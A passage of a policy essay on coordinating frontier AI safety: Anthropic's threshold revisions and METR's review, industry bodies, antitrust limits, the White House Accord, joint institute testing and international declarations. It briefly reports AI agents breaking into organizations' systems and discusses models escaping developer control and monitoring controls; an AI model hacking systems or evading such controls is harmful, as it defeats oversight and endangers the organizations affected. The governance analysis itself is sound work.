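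Version 3.0 gets a mixed result. Anthropic replaced its fixed lists of future safeguards with a requirement for strong arguments because it had found the lists too rigid, which counts as learning. Its change to the promise to pause does not count as learning, because the stated reason was about competitors and concerned something that had not happened yet.

The test leaves some cases unclear because a company may cite no evidence of either kind. The timing of a change can help in those cases. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, about a week before first applying it to a model, which looks bad even if the argument about insiders is right.

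The February 2026 threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May wording lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 but raised the required capability, so that a model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that greatly helped an expert team but could not replace such a specialist might therefore have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

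Anthropic and OpenAI could object to the test itself. They think competitors' conduct is evidence about risk, because withholding a dangerous model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. This argument is fairly good for misuse but much weaker for accidents. Suppose Cedar's published model creates a 2 per cent chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and Alder is about to release a similar model. If the same attackers would use either one, Alder's release adds almost nothing to the risk. But if the danger is that each model might escape its developer's control, and the two chances are independent, the total risk rises from 2 per cent to 1 − 0.98², or nearly 4 per cent. Anthropic's February change covered both kinds of risk without distinguishing between them.

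### A threshold that was hard to measure

Anthropic used several definitions of its threshold for automated AI research in 2026. In February, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, there were two ways to meet it. The first was for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was "dramatic acceleration", meaning progress at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. For the second, automation also had to be a plausible major cause, and the trend had to point to further acceleration.

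Doubling is a demanding standard because it requires a developer to make two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. The developer would therefore need a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a single year. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

The August risk report showed how difficult it is to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version said that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR read, said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 for METR's overall estimate.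 With that much uncertainty, whoever picks the central estimate largely decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

METR published its findings on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* records that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold already looked crossed. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, had warned investors in a 2 November filing that it might be close to the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that draws on Gizmodo, says the 10 November version treated the threshold as reached.

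This may be the best example so far of outside review changing how a developer applied its own threshold. But Anthropic had the same data as METR and was already doing its own analysis, so the example doesn't prove that the review caused the change. Securities law may also have helped, since a company that misleads investors about a known risk can face expensive lawsuits.

Anthropic was still willing to pause after it withdrew its promise. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, adds that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also barred any new model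 that advances the frontier from helping to build its successors for the first 14 days, except in safety work. But the company chose when to pause and for how long. Under the old policy, it would at least have had to explain a decision to carry on.

### What formal standards bodies can do

A threshold that one company can reword five months after setting it is a weak shared standard. The obvious alternative is a formal standards body such as ISO, where many countries have to agree on a text, though ISO's five-year revision cycle is slow.

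For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about this problem. The experts thought the international standards bodies had strong reputations, sound procedures and broad membership. Governments also give these bodies' work legal weight. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, and a company that follows certain European standards is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act.

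The experts also saw four weaknesses: few companies adopt international AI standards, participation is difficult, standards bodies handle disputes about values poorly, and AI is too complex and changes too fast for them to keep up. For example, ISO and its sister organization published a specification on unwanted bias in 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, but it did not focus on language models.

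Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should stick to well-established "trailing-edge" problems. They recommend that newer, more agile organizations write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, in partnership with the formal bodies so that companies and states cannot shop around for the most convenient rules. Their case study was fairness in language models, and they don't claim it represents other areas. Fairness involves more dispute about values than, say, a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network, so formal bodies might find it easier to agree on safety tests. But frontier safety tests probably also go out of date faster, which strengthens the argument for having more agile organizations write them.

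The choice of specialist body matters a lot. The Frontier Model Forum already publishes technical reports that work much like standards, but it belongs to the developers, so they would be setting the tests for their own models. AI safety institutes are more independent, and some have tried out tests jointly. Paskov and colleagues propose a task force of vetted independent researchers within the bodies created by the EU's AI Act. It could sit within the Act's advisory forum, where the European standards committee CEN has a permanent seat. CEN cooperates formally with ISO, so methods that worked well in the task force could later be adopted into international standards, which take longer to develop.

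Formal bodies could reasonably set the parts of a test that change slowly. A five-year cycle is probably fine for a rule that every result must be reported with the harness, the number of attempts and how cheating was handled, but it is far too slow for the questions. The best model scored about half a per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026, and about six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness.

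## How companies coordinate with one another

A shared test needs a coordinating body to replace leaked questions, collect everyone's results and call revision meetings. When developers run the body, it also pools information that each member might otherwise keep to itself, drafts common practices and decides which companies may join. A company left out may have to work under standards that its competitors wrote.

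### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. To qualify, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a commitment to safety and contribute to the joint work. The members pay for the Forum. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropists announced a separate fund of more than $10 million for safety research.

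The Forum's most visible products are its technical reports, which in 2025 covered how to set thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports help members describe their methods in the same terms, which makes the methods easier to compare, but they do not grade companies, and members can ignore them.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The first kind is probably the easiest to share. If one company finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model, it loses almost nothing by telling the competitor. It loses more by warning the competitor about a dangerous capability, because the warning reveals what its own unreleased model can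 do.

The clearest known case of sharing concerns the copying of models. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described how the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one against its owner's terms. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, so there is a safety reason to stop this. But US officials reportedly also estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The case suggests that rivals can cooperate when they all gain from it and the threat comes from outside the group, but it is little evidence that Alder would share a finding that could delay its own release.

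OpenAI confirmed the arrangement, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, and most of the details came from anonymous sources. Outsiders can read the Forum's reports but seem to have no figures on how many warnings members exchange or how many lead to a fix. The Forum can't inspect members or force them to disclose anything or hold back a model. A member that left would lose some useful information, whereas a utility that left the nuclear industry's INPO would risk its insurance.

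### Plans for a stronger body

Three of the Forum's founders have a more ambitious plan to create a standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they now planned to go ahead without that oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

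The fullest account of the plans for this Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. If it did the last two well, it would fix real weaknesses, because the promises are vague and developers currently choose their own auditors.

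The organizers had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, as CAISI already does. Their candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. She is well qualified, but SAFA would presumably have to decide whether to accredit METR.

SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers, but the comparison overstates SAFA's authority. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and operates under the supervision of a federal agency. No law would require a developer to join SAFA. The organizers did not expect to cover Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, and some people in the industry worried that those developers would have little say in the standards. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, and said that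 companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organization.

### Which exchanges antitrust law allows

Competitors who meet to discuss their products can break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that some agreements, such as price fixing or a bare agreement between competitors to produce less, are illegal per se, which means a court does not ask whether they had good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

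Suppose Alder and Birch try four kinds of cooperation, in roughly rising order of legal risk:

1. Alder warns Birch about a jailbreak. This resembles the sharing of technical data about cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said such sharing was unlikely to raise concerns if companies designed it properly.
2. They agree to allow ten attempts at each puzzle when they test their models. Each company still decides what to do about its own results. The main danger is that they might design the test so that a competitor fails it.
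3. They agree not to release any model above a certain threshold without specified safeguards. They have now jointly limited what each may sell. They could defend this as a safety standard, but a rival that publishes its weights, and so can't meet the condition, could argue that they meant to exclude it.
4. They agree to wait six months before training a larger model. Customers get better models later, and neither company can win them over by moving sooner. A court could well treat this as a restriction of output and find it illegal per se.

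Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats threat indicators, model vulnerabilities and incident reports as safer subjects for cooperation under antitrust law than release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation. It also puts technical standards on the riskier side, so even cooperation on standards needs some care.

Either company may lawfully delay its own model for as long as it likes. The legal risk comes from agreeing to delay together.

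Good motives offer companies limited protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept a defence that competition itself was harmful. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

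### The legal protections on offer

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

Regulators were unenthusiastic about the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, quoted by Mondaq, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

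Several weaker protections exist or are under discussion:

- An existing statute on cooperative research guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason, and limits the damages they can face if they notify the government. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for an agreement about pace.
- The agencies could issue new guidelines. Their old ones, from 2000, described certain collaborations that they would normally leave alone, but they withdrew these in December 2024. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) shows that they were still working on an update in July 2026.
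- Companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting.
- Congress could pass a narrow exemption. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, mentions a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would cover the sharing of threat information. If that description is right, the bill would protect the exchanges that are already the safest.

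Most of the experts on the Chamber's panel opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. But guidance only covers what the agencies will do, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports one such lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

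The regulators are probably right about most safety cooperation. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that companies have more room than the debate over a waiver suggests. They can warn one another about attacks and compare test methods, which covers much of what peer review requires. But if a revision meeting concludes that nobody should release a certain kind of model yet, the companies would need more than informal talks with the Justice Department.

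### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after AI agents had broken into several organizations' systems. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The whole text is 308 words long, by the count in Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

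1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
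4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the Frontier Model Forum, so the Accord's meetings bring together a different group of companies from the Forum's.

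Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and does not require companies to publish their audits. It also does not define who counts as independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single test method. Alder could therefore hire a lenient auditor, agree on easy tests, keep the report private and still claim to have kept every promise.

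Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that because the companies' promises are public, the FTC could punish a company that breaks them. The FTC can generally act against companies that deceive consumers. Deception would be fairly easy to prove if a company claimed to have an auditor and had none, but very hard to prove if the dispute was over whether its controls were "robust". The Cato Institute likes the Accord's flexibility but worries that such vague terms leave the government free to punish a company it dislikes.

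The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, thinks the regular meetings could be the most important part if they work as the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted. It seems doubtful that they would. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had acted together to raise prices, the Supreme Court held that approval from government officials gave no immunity without authority from Congress. The president's signature might make a federal lawsuit less likely, but it would not stop a private one.

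### What supporters and critics said

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the Accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. The National Law Review argues in the Accord's favour that a duty to have working controls and independent tests may age better than a regulation that prescribes how companies must build their models.

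Critics mostly doubted that the companies would police themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". The Center for AI Safety said the Accord's commitments hardly go beyond what frontier developers had already promised. This is largely true of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both pledged earlier that month to embed outside evaluators, but it is less clear for Nvidia and xAI.

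### The December deadlines

The signed text had no dates. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attending in its place. CNA quotes the White House statement that followed, which set these milestones:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
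| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Put in place minimum internal standards for its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of its independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, much as the Seoul deadline did for safety frameworks. But the statement requires only an announcement about the control process, so outsiders may not learn who the auditor is or what it finds. A company that had no auditor on 3 December could sign a contract within four weeks, but it could hardly finish a serious audit before its board committee met in January. The first compliance reviews may therefore rely mostly on reports from the company's own staff.

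The board meeting is also the only milestone that the White House described as an aim. This is unfortunate because the board committee is the body that would have to make management act if an audit found problems.

### How the Accord compares with the experimentalist cycle

| Step in the cycle | In the Accord? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shared view of the problem | Partly | Six companies and the president agreed on it; smaller developers and civil society groups did not sign |
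| Framework with open-ended goals | Yes | "Robust" controls, with no fixed method |
| Local discretion | Yes | Each company designs its controls and picks its auditor |
| Reporting and peer review | Mostly missing | Reports go to the company's own board, and nobody has to show them to the other signatories |
| Regular revision | Partly | The companies will meet regularly on standards, but without a timetable or any link to audit results |

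The text of the accord does not provide for peer review, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Google, for example, has no right to see what Meta's auditor found and no duty to respond if Meta criticizes Google's controls.

Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. If it received all six audits, it could compare them and report the differences at the companies' regular meetings. The signatories could also compare the audits themselves, at least for test methods and security flaws, by bringing a summary of each to the first meeting after January. They wouldn't need to wait for a waiver. For antitrust reasons, the summaries would have to leave out release dates and training plans, but reviewers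 don't need either to judge a test method.

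## How governments coordinate with one another

Governments could do some of the comparing that the White House Accord leaves out. They have three tasks, which people often run together:

1. Measurement means agreeing how to test a model, so that two institutes testing the same model get the same result.
2. Reporting means getting developers to describe their safety work in a form that others can compare.
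3. Requirements are agreements about what a developer must do, or must not release, when a test goes badly.

Governments have got furthest with measurement and have barely started on requirements.

### The institutes' first joint test

Most of the work on measurement happens in the network of AI safety institutes, which its ten members founded in November 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025 the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that the group was now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to remain a member.

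In the network's first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Models already did very well on both, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together. The table gives the scores from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

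| Institute | GSM8K, first result (%) | GSM8K, after debugging (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Two of them used the same examples, yet the first scores were up to 6.5 points apart. The institutes then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose and the gap shrank to 1.6 points.

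The gap on the reading test arose because the American institute chose to let the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two chose to keep theirs basic. Neither approach is wrong, so the institutes had no bug to fix and looked instead at the range of scores across set-ups. A rule with a threshold of 80 would have covered the model under one set-up but not the others, as with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

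This is a small example of the experimentalist cycle. Each institute tried its own method, the others reviewed it, and one of them corrected its result. But it was about as easy a case as anyone could find, because Meta had already released the model and no institute lost anything by admitting a mistake.

### Testing agents, and who gets to run the tests

In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

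The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. The network published results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). In the part that Singapore led, two models worked through about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, where they might leak sensitive information or help with fraud. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40 per cent in English. Pass rates had reached about 99 per cent in the earlier exercise, where the models held conversations, though the models and topics were different.

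The institutes also had two other models grade the agents. These graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. A government that relied on such graders would rate agents as safer than its own experts would.

The British, Australian and EU teams ran hacking tests on two other models and varied the settings. Making the output more random worsened one model's performance but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt added almost no successes. The agents also ran into bugs in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. The institutes now advise evaluators to test settings on a few tasks first and to check that every task could be completed.

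The Singaporean and Korean institutes followed this up in 2026 with a joint test of three agents, which Baek, Noh and colleagues describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The institutes agreed on 12 everyday tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and each built its own test environment to see whether the set-up changed the findings. None of the agents did every task both correctly and safely. An agent that fails before it sends an email cannot leak anything in that email, so it can look safe just because it failed. The institutes left such cases out of the safety score and counted them separately.

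An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to run one alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating answers to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. An institute that needs Britain or Singapore to run the tests can't easily peer-review British or Singaporean results.

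The US took part in neither of the later exercises, although it is still a member. Since then the network has concentrated on guidance. By early 2026 its members had agreed on eight principles, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Under these principles, evaluators should, for example, decide what a test is for before they design it and report how uncertain the results are.

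The network completed its first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul later that year. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings and scoring rules make results comparable, how to bring out a model's abilities, and which logs to keep. Most of these parts of a test change slowly enough that a formal standard could specify them. None of them concerns the score at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

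### Comparing what companies report

The G7's Hiroshima code of 2023 lists eleven actions for developers, but at first nobody had a common way to find out who was following them. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code. It is a questionnaire with seven parts, on how an organization:

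- identifies and evaluates risks
- manages those risks and secures its systems
- informs the public about its models
- governs itself and handles incidents
- marks AI-generated content
- supports research on safety
- serves wider human interests

Twenty organizations, from OpenAI and Google to Japanese telecoms companies, answered in the first round in 2025. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

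A common questionnaire improves on the White House commitments, where Wang and colleagues had to search each company's documents for evidence. But companies answer mostly in prose. If Alder writes that it red-teams its models extensively and Birch writes that outside experts spent 400 hours on its latest model, a reader learns something about Birch but very little about which company is more careful. A developer with something to hide can also decline to answer. The framework provides the reporting that an experimentalist scheme needs, but somebody else would have to review the reports.

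Governments have made less progress on reporting incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent of them, so at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What states agreed at the summits

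At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm and that they should work together to understand the risks.

Governments probably came closest to a shared requirement at the Seoul summit of May 2024, where companies promised to write safety frameworks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds at which the risks from an AI system would be severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit. China took part in the meeting but did not sign their statement.

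The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. Its main text was Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), on sustainable and inclusive AI. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China among the 58 signatories. The US and the UK did not sign.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry. Informaticien.be's *Le Royaume-Uni et les États-Unis refusent de signer la déclaration internationale* reports that the British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and too thin on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British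 research body, said it was hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. A stricter text might have suited Britain better, but it would presumably have made the United States even less willing to sign.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. This time the US endorsed the declaration, as did China. The declaration's call for secure and trustworthy AI is so general that it is hard to see what any developer would have to change.

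### The Paris declaration of November 2026

President Macron tried again on 9 November 2026 with a much smaller group of about fifty people, who took part in Paris or by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK, as well as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and executives from seven companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarizes the Élysée's communiqué in detail.

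France and its eight guests make nine governments, the same number as on the Dutch list of signatories. The three governments missing from the Canadian list all attended the meeting. The Dutch list may therefore be a record of who attended, which would explain Japan's inclusion better than a mix-up with Sakana AI. If so, Britain's signature is uncertain too.

The communiqué contains six main commitments:

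- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, building on the institutes' network. Tests will pay special attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control.
- The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public directory.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a special international mechanism for this.
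- Governments plan confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report risks.
- Developers will publish the known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build ways to interrupt them and strengthen internal oversight.
- Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The directory could be the most useful of these. Anyone could compare Alder's results with Birch's and ask why they differ, as the three institutes did with their maths scores. But somebody has to decide which results are sensitive, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that if companies decide, the most informative results will be left out. The network has not settled this either, although its Canadian member has argued for publishing as much as possible and withholding only material such as weapons data and details of jailbreaks.

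Libnanews (2026) points out that the communiqué has neither a timetable nor sanctions. The missing timetable may be the worse omission, since most of the Seoul companies met their deadline or came close without facing sanctions.

The participants also wanted different things from the declaration. According to the UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to advance work on international AI standards when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchange between countries on how to assess risks, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

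### China's own soft law

China has signed neither of the two agreements that go furthest on safety, the Seoul ministers' statement and the November declaration, but it has soft law of its own. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models and be more open about what the models can do. These commitments are close to what American companies had promised the White House, but they leave out the Seoul promise to stop if a model's risk can't be kept below a threshold. Zhipu signed the Seoul promise as well.

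A national standards committee also published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version gives more attention to loss of control and to AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, which are also the main risks covered in Western safety frameworks.

The World Internet Conference report is further evidence that experts on both sides think alike. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led it, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. For the gravest risks, they recommend testing before deployment, with capability thresholds fixed in advance and a way to shut the system down. They also want countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable. Most Western safety researchers would probably agree with all of this. But the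 report does not represent any government's position, and it leaves out military AI, on which governments would find it much harder to agree.

Some Western plans for cooperation also seem to leave out China. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Macron called on democracies to unite, partly to keep powerful AI out of the hands of authoritarian regimes, according to cash.ch's *G7-Gipfel*. Some of these democracies planned a platform for common standards.

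### The dialogue between the US and China

The US and China have therefore mostly dealt with each other directly. Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The Chinese commerce ministry said officials held a first exchange during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two presidents confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

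The United States and China describe their AI dialogue differently. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the inaugural talks would take place in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the "next round" of an AI dialogue would take place in November. China also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

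Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would bring China's government into the work on measurement for the first time.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or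 when the two sides would negotiate them. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate talks planned for November.

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. It will be easiest to use when the danger comes from outside both countries, such as a criminal group with a stolen model. In May, Bessent named keeping models away from such groups as a main purpose. A warning that an American or Chinese developer has lost control of its own agents would be much more embarrassing to send. The US also tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

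### Why agreed tests need not lead to agreed rules

The US is the clearest example of a government that accepts shared methods but not shared rules. The network's best-practice document builds on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, yet the US signed neither of the two Paris declarations.

Governments can accept the same test result and still want different rules. A test can show what a model is able to do, but a rule also depends on how much risk a government will accept and who has to pay for the safeguards. Suppose two governments accept that Cedar's model lets amateurs break into a poorly protected network three times in ten. One has hospitals that run on old software and wants to stop the release. The other has hundreds of companies that build products on Cedar's models and would settle for a warning. Repeating the test would not resolve their disagreement.

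Institutes may also agree easily because their agreements are not binding. Most of them cannot block a model's release, so a government can let its scientists endorse a testing method without conceding anything. Better tests could even make agreement on rules harder, because once everyone can see whose models would fail, the likely losers have a reason to resist. Eberlein made this argument about electricity.

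Shared science helped supporters of the Montreal Protocol make their case, and common tests might do the same for AI. Two years is not long to wait. But the US also threatened trade measures during the ozone talks. In AI, a similar threat would most likely have to come from the US, which has so far been one of the most reluctant governments.

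## How rivalry changes the incentive to comply

Governments may also hesitate to act on a shared test result because each worries about what the others will do, and developers have the same worry. A company that keeps a safety promise usually loses time, which its rivals may use to overtake it. Whether keeping the promise is still in the company's interest depends on a few quantities, which a small game with invented numbers can illustrate.

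### A game with two developers

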